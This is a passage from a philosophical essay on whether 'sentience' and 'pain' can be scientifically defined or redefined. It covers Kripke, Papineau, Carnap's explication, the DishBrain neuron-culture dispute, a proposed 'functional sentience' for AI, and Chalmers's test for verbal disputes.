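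With jade, not much depends on the answer. A customer who knows whether a stone is nephrite or jadeite, and can see its polish, has nothing left to find out. But if we called the robot's state "silicon pain" and our own "carbon pain", we would still want to know whether silicon pain hurts. Block (2002) makes a related point in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*. Nobody has to explain what jade's two minerals have in common, because jade is a category in name only. But if an android and a person both feel pain, they really have something in common that science should be able to explain.

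Context can't settle the question either. Putnam considers animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have silicon-based chemistry, and says that whether they are tigers depends on the context. This is reasonable, since a photographer and a geneticist may have different purposes. But whether a Martian tiger is in pain doesn't depend on the purposes of the person asking.

### Pain and the two senses of "seems"

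Kripke helped to develop the theory about samples, but he thought that pain differs from water and heat. In *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in 1970, he considers the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules. Heat and the feeling of heat can occur separately. Chilli feels hot in the mouth without warming it, and a fire is hot even when nobody is there to feel it. Pain can't be separated from the feeling of pain, because someone is in pain if, and only if, they feel as though they are.

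Kripke argued against identifying pain with a brain process. If they were the same thing, neither could exist without the other, yet it seems possible to imagine pain without the brain process. When we seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, we can say we have imagined only the *feeling* of heat. That explanation doesn't work for pain, because the feeling of pain is pain.

The difference also affects the comparison with water. The inhabitants of another Twin Earth might have a completely different chemistry but burns that feel to them just as ours do to us. It would be very strange to say that they aren't in pain, even though the liquid in their lakes may not be water. In a passage Bayne and Shea quote, Peter Carruthers says that we use "water" to refer to an underlying nature, but words for experiences to refer "just to those felt qualities themselves".

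Bayne and Shea reply that the felt quality might itself be a natural kind. If so, anyone who refers to the felt quality refers to a natural kind, whether they mean to or not. Block illustrates how this could work with a cramp, which he can think of as a muscle contraction or, while attending to how it feels, as "this thing in my leg". The *feeling* of the cramp might likewise be a single brain process that we can think about in two ways. If this is right, scientists could still discover what pain is, despite Kripke's argument.

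There is a limit to what scientists could discover pain to be. A jeweller's test can show that a ring isn't gold even if it looks golden, but a missing biological property can't show that a patient in agony isn't in pain. If something hurts without the property, the property isn't the nature of pain.

Kripke's argument is about how things seem to the one who has the feeling. It is easy to read too much into it, because "seems" can also describe how someone looks to others. An actor writhing on stage may seem to the audience to be in pain, though nothing seems painful to the actor. A surgical patient who is awake but paralysed may seem to everyone else to feel nothing while being in terrible pain. Kripke isn't claiming that whatever looks to other people as if it is in pain must be in pain.

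The meaning-change objection relies on how a thing seems to observers, rather than how things seem to the thing itself. Its first premise is that people introduced words such as "feels" for things that seem to observers to feel, and a biological test overrules appearances of this kind. Observers can be wrong about pain just as they can be wrong about gold. Someone who argues that a chatbot must feel afraid because seeming afraid is the same as being afraid has confused the two senses of "seeming". The chatbot seems afraid to the person reading its words, but the question is whether anything seems frightening to the chatbot.

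The other sense of "seems" supports a narrower objection. Anyone who says that a machine isn't sentient because it doesn't maintain itself, *even if things hurt it*, has changed the meaning of "sentient". Seth's hypothesis doesn't change the meaning, because it implies that nothing would hurt a machine that doesn't maintain itself.

### When the samples leave the question open

The comparison with water also assumes that there is always a correct answer about what a word refers to. Brown and Papineau argue that often there isn't one until people have to choose. Physicists once explained heat by caloric, a fluid that supposedly flowed from hot things to cold ones. When they found that no such fluid existed, they said that caloric didn't exist. Astronomers once believed that the stars were fixed in rotating spheres, but they continued to believe in stars after finding that there were no spheres.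 Brown and Papineau think that each group could have chosen differently. Physicists could have said that caloric had turned out to be a form of energy, because earlier speakers had never needed to decide whether caloric had to be a fluid.

In 1818 a New York jury faced a similar choice when it had to decide whether a law on the inspection of fish oil covered whale oil. A naturalist testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury decided that the law covered whale oil. People agreed about which animals were whales but disagreed about the word "fish", which many of them used for anything that lived and swam in the sea.

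Papineau thinks that words for feelings are similarly indefinite when we apply them to beings very unlike ourselves. He is a materialist, so he doesn't think the silicon double could have or lack some extra ingredient beyond its material properties. Once we know all of those, the only remaining question is which of them "pain" refers to, and he argues that our use of the word doesn't settle it. According to Times Higher Education's *No way into Moggy's mind*, his favourite comparison is the question of whether he is bald. On his view, even an omniscient God couldn't say whether the double feels pain. Putnam had reached a similar conclusion about robots in 1964, with a different argument.

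*Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) finds several problems with Papineau's argument and concludes that it fails. The comparison with baldness is also hard to accept. A borderline bald man can see all there is to know about his hair in the mirror, whereas it seems that the double must either be suffering or not. Papineau could reply that this reaction assumes a fact beyond the material ones, which a materialist has no reason to believe in. That reply is consistent, but anyone who has to decide whether to switch off the double's painkillers would find it hard to rely on.

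Block agrees that we can't tell, but he thinks there may still be an answer. His example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek* whose mental states relate to one another and to his behaviour much as ours do, but whose brain works in a fundamentally different way. Block argues that we have no idea what evidence would give us good grounds for believing that Data is or isn't conscious. The science of consciousness has to start from humans and creatures with similar brains, and we don't know how to extend it to something that lacks our physical properties. Block allows that we may one day learn how, but he says our present ignorance is no reason to think that Data feels nothing, or that there is no fact about whether he does.

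On Papineau's view, a biological test that excludes Data would make a vague word more precise, as biologists did with "fish", so it would be neither a discovery nor a complete change of subject. On Block's view, the test might give the right answer, but nobody could currently know that it did.

### What evidence would favour biology

Block argues that scientists accepted that water is H2O because this explains so much, not just because the two are always found together. Ice floats, for example, because water molecules form an open lattice when they freeze, which takes up more room than the liquid. A biological theory of feeling could be accepted in the same way, by explaining facts about feeling that theories based only on functional organisation don't.

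Some brain processes are felt and others aren't, and this difference needs explaining. Being alive can't explain it, because the neurons that control blood pressure without our noticing are just as alive as those involved in a toothache, and they maintain themselves just as well. Some more specific biological difference might. Suppose researchers found a chemical process that was present during every reported experience and stopped whenever experience stopped, even when the brain's measured information processing stayed the same. This would be evidence for a biological account of sentience. A functionalist could answer that the measurements had missed part of the processing, but would then have to say which part and look for it.

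Experiments with artificial replacements would be less informative than they sound. If a patient received silicon neurons and reported numbness instead of pain, the new neurons evidently wouldn't be doing everything the old ones did. A functionalist could then blame the missing functions, while a supporter of the biological view could blame the silicon. A report of no change wouldn't settle the question either, just as the testimony of Lycan's Henrietta doesn't.

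Evidence about unconscious processes in humans could give us reason to doubt that a particular machine is sentient. Block imagines finding that an android's equivalent of pain is a type of state that, in humans, regulates the pituitary gland without our feeling anything. This would weaken the case that the android feels pain, even though it behaved exactly as before. It wouldn't prove that the android felt nothing, since the same type of state might work differently in another setting.

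Brian McLaughlin argues that we already give more weight to what things are made of than to how they function. We are confident that newborn babies and paralysed patients with advanced Alzheimer's disease feel, although neither function much like healthy adults. We would be much less confident about a robot that functioned exactly like a baby. This is a good reason to treat a human body as strong evidence of feeling, but it doesn't show that feeling requires a human body. Similarly, a Glaswegian accent can be good evidence that someone comes from Glasgow, even though some people from Glasgow don't have one.

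No one has yet found a biological process that explains feeling where a functional explanation fails. Studies of anaesthesia and brainstem injury connect consciousness with particular activity in the brain, but biological and functional theories both predict this connection, because in humans the functions depend on the biology. The same is true of the tests that Shea and Bayne propose for vegetative patients. The evidence is more useful for ruling out simple proposals. Homeostasis and self-production continue in bodies that have permanently lost the capacity to feel, so neither can be all there is to feeling, although either could be part of it.

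## Redefining sentience on purpose

A defender of a biological test can also accept that it changes the meaning of "sentient" and argue that the change is worth making. It is unclear whether the old meaning covers bacteria or robots, and scientists often replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication.

This reply is incompatible with the comparison to water. The comparison implies that research can discover what "sentient" referred to all along, so a baker who says that yeast feels nothing might turn out to be wrong. If biologists instead choose a new meaning, the baker may still be right in the old sense, and the biologists have to show that their new concept is more useful.

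### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap explained the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The first step is to make clear, with examples, which use of a word needs replacing and for what purpose. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it applies to sentences and left "true friend" alone. The new concept should then meet four requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes as matters of degree:

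1. It is similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most of the relevant cases.
2. It is exact, with explicit rules for its use.
3. It is fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it helps people to state many general laws.
4. It is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) describes Carnap's example of replacing "warmer", as judged by touch, with temperature. The two concepts are similar because things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. There are exact rules for measuring temperature with a thermometer, and the concept appears in simple laws, such as the one relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume. Adopting it didn't require people to give up the old concept altogether, and a physicist can still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots.

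The example of "fish" shows how much Carnap would allow a new concept to differ from the one it replaces. People used to count whales as fish, and zoologists stopped because a class without whales was more useful for biology. Carnap thought even a clear-cut use of a word could change for the sake of fruitfulness. He also gave the zoologists' concept a separate name, *Piscis*. On his account, the New York jurors who counted whale oil as fish oil were using an older concept that suited merchants well enough.

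Carnap didn't think a vague concept had a single correct replacement. He accepted two concepts of probability, for example, one for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and one for how often something happens in the long run. So someone who defines sentience as homeostasis can't say that people who use the word differently are wrong about sentience.

### Changing the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication doesn't solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. He wrote that answering a question about an ordinary concept by giving rules for a scientific one was "to change the subject".

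One of his examples is an object that feels warm to one person and cold to another, so that someone may wonder whether it is really warm, really cold or neither. A thermometer doesn't resolve this, because the puzzle arises from how things feel and the thermometer measures something else. Similarly, if someone asks whether a crab suffers in boiling water, telling them that the crab is regulating its internal chemistry doesn't help.

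Carnap replied that many traditional problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear when people speak more precisely. He may be right about some questions about sentience. Papineau, who thinks there is no fact about whether a silicon double feels pain, could welcome a definition that simply settles the matter. But whether a paralysed surgical patient is in pain is a legitimate question, and anaesthetists would still need to ask it in different words if a new definition made it disappear.

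Philosophers now discuss this problem under the name "conceptual engineering", the deliberate improvement of concepts. Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, points out that these philosophers' worry differs from Strawson's. Strawson thought philosophers should describe the concepts people already have, so he considered revising them beside the point. Sally Haslanger, who has proposed new definitions of race and gender, accepts that revision can be useful but worries that it can go too far and answer "questions that weren't being asked".

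One way to set the limit is to say that a new concept keeps the old topic if it serves the same purpose as the old concept. The Romans divided daylight into twelve hours, so an hour was longer in summer than in winter. Modern hours are all the same length, but they still divide up the day and help people meet on time. By this standard, "hour" kept its topic even though its meaning changed.

Herman Cappelen proposes a different standard, based on whether people count as saying the same thing. A listener can correctly report that two speakers agree even if they use a word with slightly different meanings. If a farmer says that cows can suffer, and a vet with a more exact definition of suffering says so too, it is natural to report that both said cows can suffer. But if a biologist calls yeast sentient, meaning only that it regulates itself, and a baker says that yeast feels nothing, it would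 be misleading to report that they contradict each other.

Koch argues that neither standard can determine how much revision is justified or whether to keep the old word, and he recommends asking those questions directly. This helps with sentience, because biologists may have excellent reasons to study self-regulation but poor reasons to call it "sentience". Keeping the old word makes it clear which concept the new one is meant to replace, but it also invites misunderstanding, and Cappelen stresses that familiar words bring associations whatever definition a writer gives. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) think that talk of a shared topic can still help people coordinate an inquiry, although what matters for sharing a topic varies with the context. In animal welfare, it matters most whether people are still asking which creatures can suffer.

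### Scoring a homeostatic definition

Suppose a biologist defines sentience as homeostasis. This definition does badly on similarity to the word's current meaning, because it would keep people, dogs and crabs but add every plant, fungus and bacterium. By comparison, when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, more than 30,000 species still counted as fish.

Carnap allowed a new concept to differ considerably from the old one, so a long list of unexpected cases doesn't rule the definition out. Pinder, following Brun (2016), understands similarity as the ability to serve the old concept's purpose in the relevant setting. But the definition fails here too. A doctor may want to know whether an unresponsive patient could ever suffer again. A brain-dead body and a patient under an anaesthetic both regulate themselves, so the doctor can't use the definition to tell which of them could suffer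 again.

The definition does better on exactness, because a researcher can disturb the acidity inside *E. coli* and measure how quickly it recovers, which is much easier than deciding whether a bacterium feels anything. The biologist would still have to decide whether the laptop that protects its own processor counts, but could settle that with a further rule. The definition is also simple.

This biologist would only be giving homeostasis a second name, "sentience". The score for fruitfulness may look high because homeostasis appears in many generalisations about living things, but physiologists can already state all of them with the word "homeostasis". Physicists, by contrast, gained a new concept when they introduced temperature.

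Redefining "feeling" as self-regulation would make some hypotheses harder to state. Damasio proposes that feelings help complex animals to regulate themselves. Under the new definition, this would become the claim that self-regulation helps animals to regulate themselves. Researchers would need another word for the old concept of feeling before they could test his idea.

A narrower definition would do better on similarity. Solms and colleagues, for example, identify feeling with states that arise when an agent has to rank competing needs, which excludes thermostats and the reflexes that control blood pressure. But they intend this as an account of what feeling is, not only as a useful new meaning for the word. If they offered it only as a new meaning, it would no longer answer someone who asks whether their agent feels anything.

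### Neurons that learned Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) gave the word "sentience" a technical meaning and applied it to neurons in a dish, and an argument followed. The paper described DishBrain, a system built by the Australian company Cortical Labs with university researchers. The researchers took brain cells from mouse embryos or grew them from human stem cells, then spread roughly 800,000 to a million of them over a chip covered in electrodes that could both stimulate the cells and record their activity.

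The researchers then connected the chip to a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where and how often they stimulated the cells. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. The researchers fixed these regions in advance, so the cells had to change how they fired to play well.

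When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes stimulated the cells together in a regular burst lasting a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. Friston, one of the paper's authors, holds that self-organising systems act to keep their surprise low. The team therefore predicted that the cells would learn to hit the ball, since that was the only way to avoid the unpredictable stimulation.

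The main experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions. Cultures of mouse and human neurons had longer rallies in the later period. None of the controls improved, including chips without cells, a simulated paddle driven by random noise, and living cultures that controlled the paddle without receiving information about the ball. The human neurons did worse than the chips without cells at first, but ended up with longer rallies than any of the controls.

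A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses, while others received silence instead. For a third group, the ball kept bouncing after a miss without interruption. Only the cultures with the usual stimulation improved during a session, and their learning didn't reliably last from one day to the next.

This is good evidence that the cultures learned from feedback, but it doesn't show that they disliked the noise. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that regular stimulation may instead have stabilised the connections that had led to a hit, while irregular stimulation disrupted those that had led to a miss. Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre, called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

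The paper says that the cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. That definition doesn't mention pleasure, pain, experience or life. Foster meant something similar in 1883 when he called a surface sentient because it responded to stimuli, but the paper's definition also requires the system to adapt. Ashby's homeostat, a machine that responded to pushes by changing its own settings until it settled, would probably count as sentient in this sense.

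### The protest and the reply

Thirty researchers signed a letter of protest, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), in the journal that had published the paper. They objected to the paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons could show "intelligent and sentient behavior". According to Josepine Fernow on The Ethics Blog, they thought that such terms misrepresented the findings and that the paper exaggerated its importance for medicine and society. They also pointed out that journalists often repeat claims from a paper's abstract, which scientists then amplify in interviews.

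The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They said they meant their use of "sentience" to be "deflationary and principled", where "deflationary" means claiming less than people usually mean by the word. They noted that they had defined "sentience" in the original paper, and that other ordinary words, such as "surprise" and "belief", also have technical meanings in the theory behind their work.

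This is a reasonable defence against the charge of falsehood, because the cultures did meet the stated definition. But "surprise" is less likely to mislead, since nobody who reads about the surprise of a coin toss thinks the coin feels anything. People do seriously wonder whether human neurons in a dish could feel something, so a reader can easily take "exhibit sentience" in a title as an answer. The definition appears only in the body of the paper.

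The word "sentience" also wasn't necessary for the science. The title could have said that neurons learn from feedback in a simulated game without making the experiment any less interesting. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), which uses data from DishBrain, describes the system as showing "simple biological intelligence". That description covers the results without suggesting that the neurons feel anything, though some people may object to "intelligence" as well.

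The philosopher Pär Segerdahl, also writing on The Ethics Blog, compares the team's defence to the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that every serious study of language replaces the everyday notion with a technical one. Segerdahl accepts that scientists need technical concepts but asks what makes a technical concept of language a concept of *language*. If it is one only because the theorist calls it that, the theorist may no longer be studying language. He thinks that scientists who define sentience technically must likewise take account of how people ordinarily use the word.

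A definition can take account of ordinary use and still depart from it in some cases. On a cold morning, for example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Physicists can explain the difference by how much faster metal draws heat from the hand. A definition that counted DishBrain as sentient because its cells respond to stimulation would need a comparable explanation of why people are wrong to distinguish responding from feeling. Kagan and colleagues don't offer one, and they don't need to if they never meant "feeling". But by Segerdahl's standard, they then have a technical concept of responsiveness.

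Fernow adds that it may be too early to give "sentience" a fixed technical meaning, because neuroscientists don't yet know what they will learn about it. Defining it as responsiveness now could make later discoveries about feeling harder to describe. Seth avoids the word because its several senses invite confusion. He cites the DishBrain papers, which use it for mere responsiveness, while other writers use it for experiences that feel good or bad.

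In their reply, the DishBrain team proposed that papers should include glossaries and that scientists should eventually agree on standard definitions. A year later, *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024), which they helped to write, invited researchers to work towards shared definitions. By then the team thought that relying on glossaries would burden readers, especially non-experts. They suggested that authors should say whether they are using a term "empirically", for something measurable, or in a "nominally qualitative" way, for something subjective. They say that at present "learning" can be used empirically, but "phenomenal consciousness" usually can't.

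They plan to have experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. If the experts still disagree about a term, a weighted majority vote will decide. This could prevent a lot of confusion. If the 2022 title had included the label "empirical", readers would have known not to expect a claim about feeling. But a vote can only settle what researchers will call DishBrain, not whether its cells experience anything.

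### Redefining sentience for machines

The same problem arises when the new definition isn't biological. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) defines "functional sentience" for people who design AI systems. A system has it only if it processes sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative.

A signal is assertoric if the system treats it as showing how things are and can't easily ignore it. For example, in one visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. In a simplified version of Demin and colleagues' formula, the system multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a sensor in a robot's finger reports damage with a strength of 1 and a weight of 10, while a camera reports no damage with a strength of −1 and a weight of 1. The total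 is 9, so the robot still acts as if the finger were damaged.

A signal is qualitative if the system can immediately reflect and act on it, if it concerns the system's own state, and if it resembles some signals more than others. People see at once that red is more like pink than like blue. A language model can state this too, but Demin and colleagues say it may have learned only how people see colours. They think current neural networks provide the right kind of structure, because an engineer can measure how similar two patterns of activity are.

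They check the definition against pain. They say a system that couldn't tell a sharp pain from an itch or the touch of a feather wouldn't have the kind of feeling we care about. It also wouldn't have pain as we know it if the signal stopped having any effect as soon as the system found no injury. They find it hard to imagine that a machine wouldn't be distressed if it could tell its pain signals from other sensations and they kept affecting it even when it found no injury.

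This definition is closer to the ordinary idea of feeling than DishBrain's, and adding "functional" shows readers that the term is technical. But the two features don't explain why pain is unpleasant. A vivid patch of red is also assertoric and qualitative, but it doesn't distress anyone. Demin and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that engineers could build machines with sentience for colour but not for pain. Their imagined machine seems to count as distressed only because they have called its signal "pain". A collision sensor with both features would meet the definition, but whether collisions hurt it would still be an open question.

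Someone who thinks only living things can feel will say that Demin and colleagues have changed the meaning of "sentience", and a functionalist will say the same of a biologist who defines it as self-production. The objection applies equally to both definitions. Demin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs isn't the only one available, and they don't claim that a machine that met it would be conscious in every way people are.

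### What depends on the word

Demin and colleagues hope their definition will help engineers avoid accidentally building machines that suffer. This matters because many people think a being that can suffer deserves moral consideration. The Uehiro Centre's *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics*, a response to the DishBrain paper, quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

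The post compares DishBrain with slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find efficient routes between pieces of food. When researchers laid out food to match a map of places in a large urban area, the mould roughly reproduced the area's transport network. It clearly takes in information and responds to it, but few gardeners would hesitate to dig it up, because they don't think it feels anything.

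A change in the meaning of "sentient" can make a bad argument look like a good one:

1. Sentient beings deserve moral consideration.
2. DishBrain is sentient.
3. So DishBrain deserves moral consideration.

People accept the first statement because they take "sentient" to mean able to feel. In the 2022 paper's sense, the second statement means only that the cells respond and adapt. Each statement can be reasonable in its own sense, but together they don't support the conclusion.

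The mistake can also deprive something of moral consideration. If a company defined sentience as metabolism, it could announce that its robots weren't sentient and that customers therefore needn't worry about how they treated them. The robots wouldn't be sentient by that definition, but the conclusion about their treatment would follow only if nothing without metabolism could suffer, which the company wouldn't have shown. If the robots do suffer, this is the more dangerous mistake, because the definition would give people a reason to stop looking for evidence.

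Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 also uses the word. It lists the animals it covers, which are vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs, so a new scientific definition wouldn't automatically add slime mould. But a campaigner who wanted to add an animal to the list could mislead legislators by citing a paper in which "sentient" meant only "responsive".

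None of this rules out extending moral consideration to bacteria or plants. Some philosophers hold that every living thing has a good of its own that people should respect, whether or not it feels anything. They have to argue for that view, but they can do so without calling bacteria or plants sentient.

Critics can also worry about DishBrain without relying on the paper's choice of words. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, start from the DishBrain team's own assumptions about the brain and argue that the system's design may risk creating artificial suffering. Anyone who argues this has to say what in the dish might be unpleasant and why, so a critic can examine each step. The unpredictable stimulation is an obvious candidate, since the cells learned to avoid it. Solms's view that growing uncertainty is unpleasant concerns uncertainty about meeting a need, so it applies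 here only if missing the ball threatened some need of the cells, and it isn't clear that it did.

### Banning the word

When two people disagree about whether something is sentient, it helps to find out whether they disagree about the thing or only about the word. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives an example from *Moby-Dick*. Ishmael, the narrator, insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that whales have lungs and warm blood and other fish don't. The naturalist Linnaeus denied that whales are fish, but he could have agreed with Ishmael on all the facts about whales.

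Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and its synonyms, then asking whether the two people in the dispute can still state something they disagree about. The remaining disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, so that if they resolved it and were reasonable, they would also agree about the original question. If they can find such a disagreement, the dispute wasn't only about the word.

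The table applies this test to a conversation about *E. coli* between Reber, Mallatt and an imaginary physiologist. The physiologist uses "sentient" to mean "self-regulating". Reber believes that all cells feel, and Mallatt argues that they don't.

| | Is *E. coli* sentient? | Does it keep its acidity steady? | Is anything pleasant or unpleasant for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiologist | Yes | Yes | No |
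| Reber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mallatt | No | Yes | No |

The physiologist and Mallatt seem to disagree about the bacterium, but they agree once they stop using the word "sentient". Reber and the physiologist seem to agree only because they mean different things by the word. Reber and Mallatt really disagree, and avoiding the word helps them see what they disagree about. They could then discuss whether the first cells could have survived without feeling, or what it means that anaesthetics stop single-celled organisms from responding.

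The same test suggests that much of the argument about DishBrain was verbal. If both sides accept that the cultures adapted to feedback, and neither claims that the cells felt anything, they don't disagree about the dish. But Chalmers points out that a dispute about a word can still matter. Whether people call something "torture" affects how they respond to it, even when they agree about what happened. "Sentient" has a similar effect, so Balci and colleagues had a good reason to object to its use even if they agreed with Kagan and colleagues about the cells.

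The test has one exception, which is especially relevant to feeling. If Reber and Mallatt ban "pleasant", "unpleasant", "hurts" and "experience" as well as "sentient", they might have no words left to state their disagreement, but they could still disagree about whether acid hurts a bacterium. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. In a language whose only moral word was "good", for example, banning that word would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement they might still have. Chalmers thinks that in a language like English, this happens only with especially basic concepts. Feeling is plausibly one of them, since people usually explain it with near-synonyms or with examples, such as a burn or a toothache.
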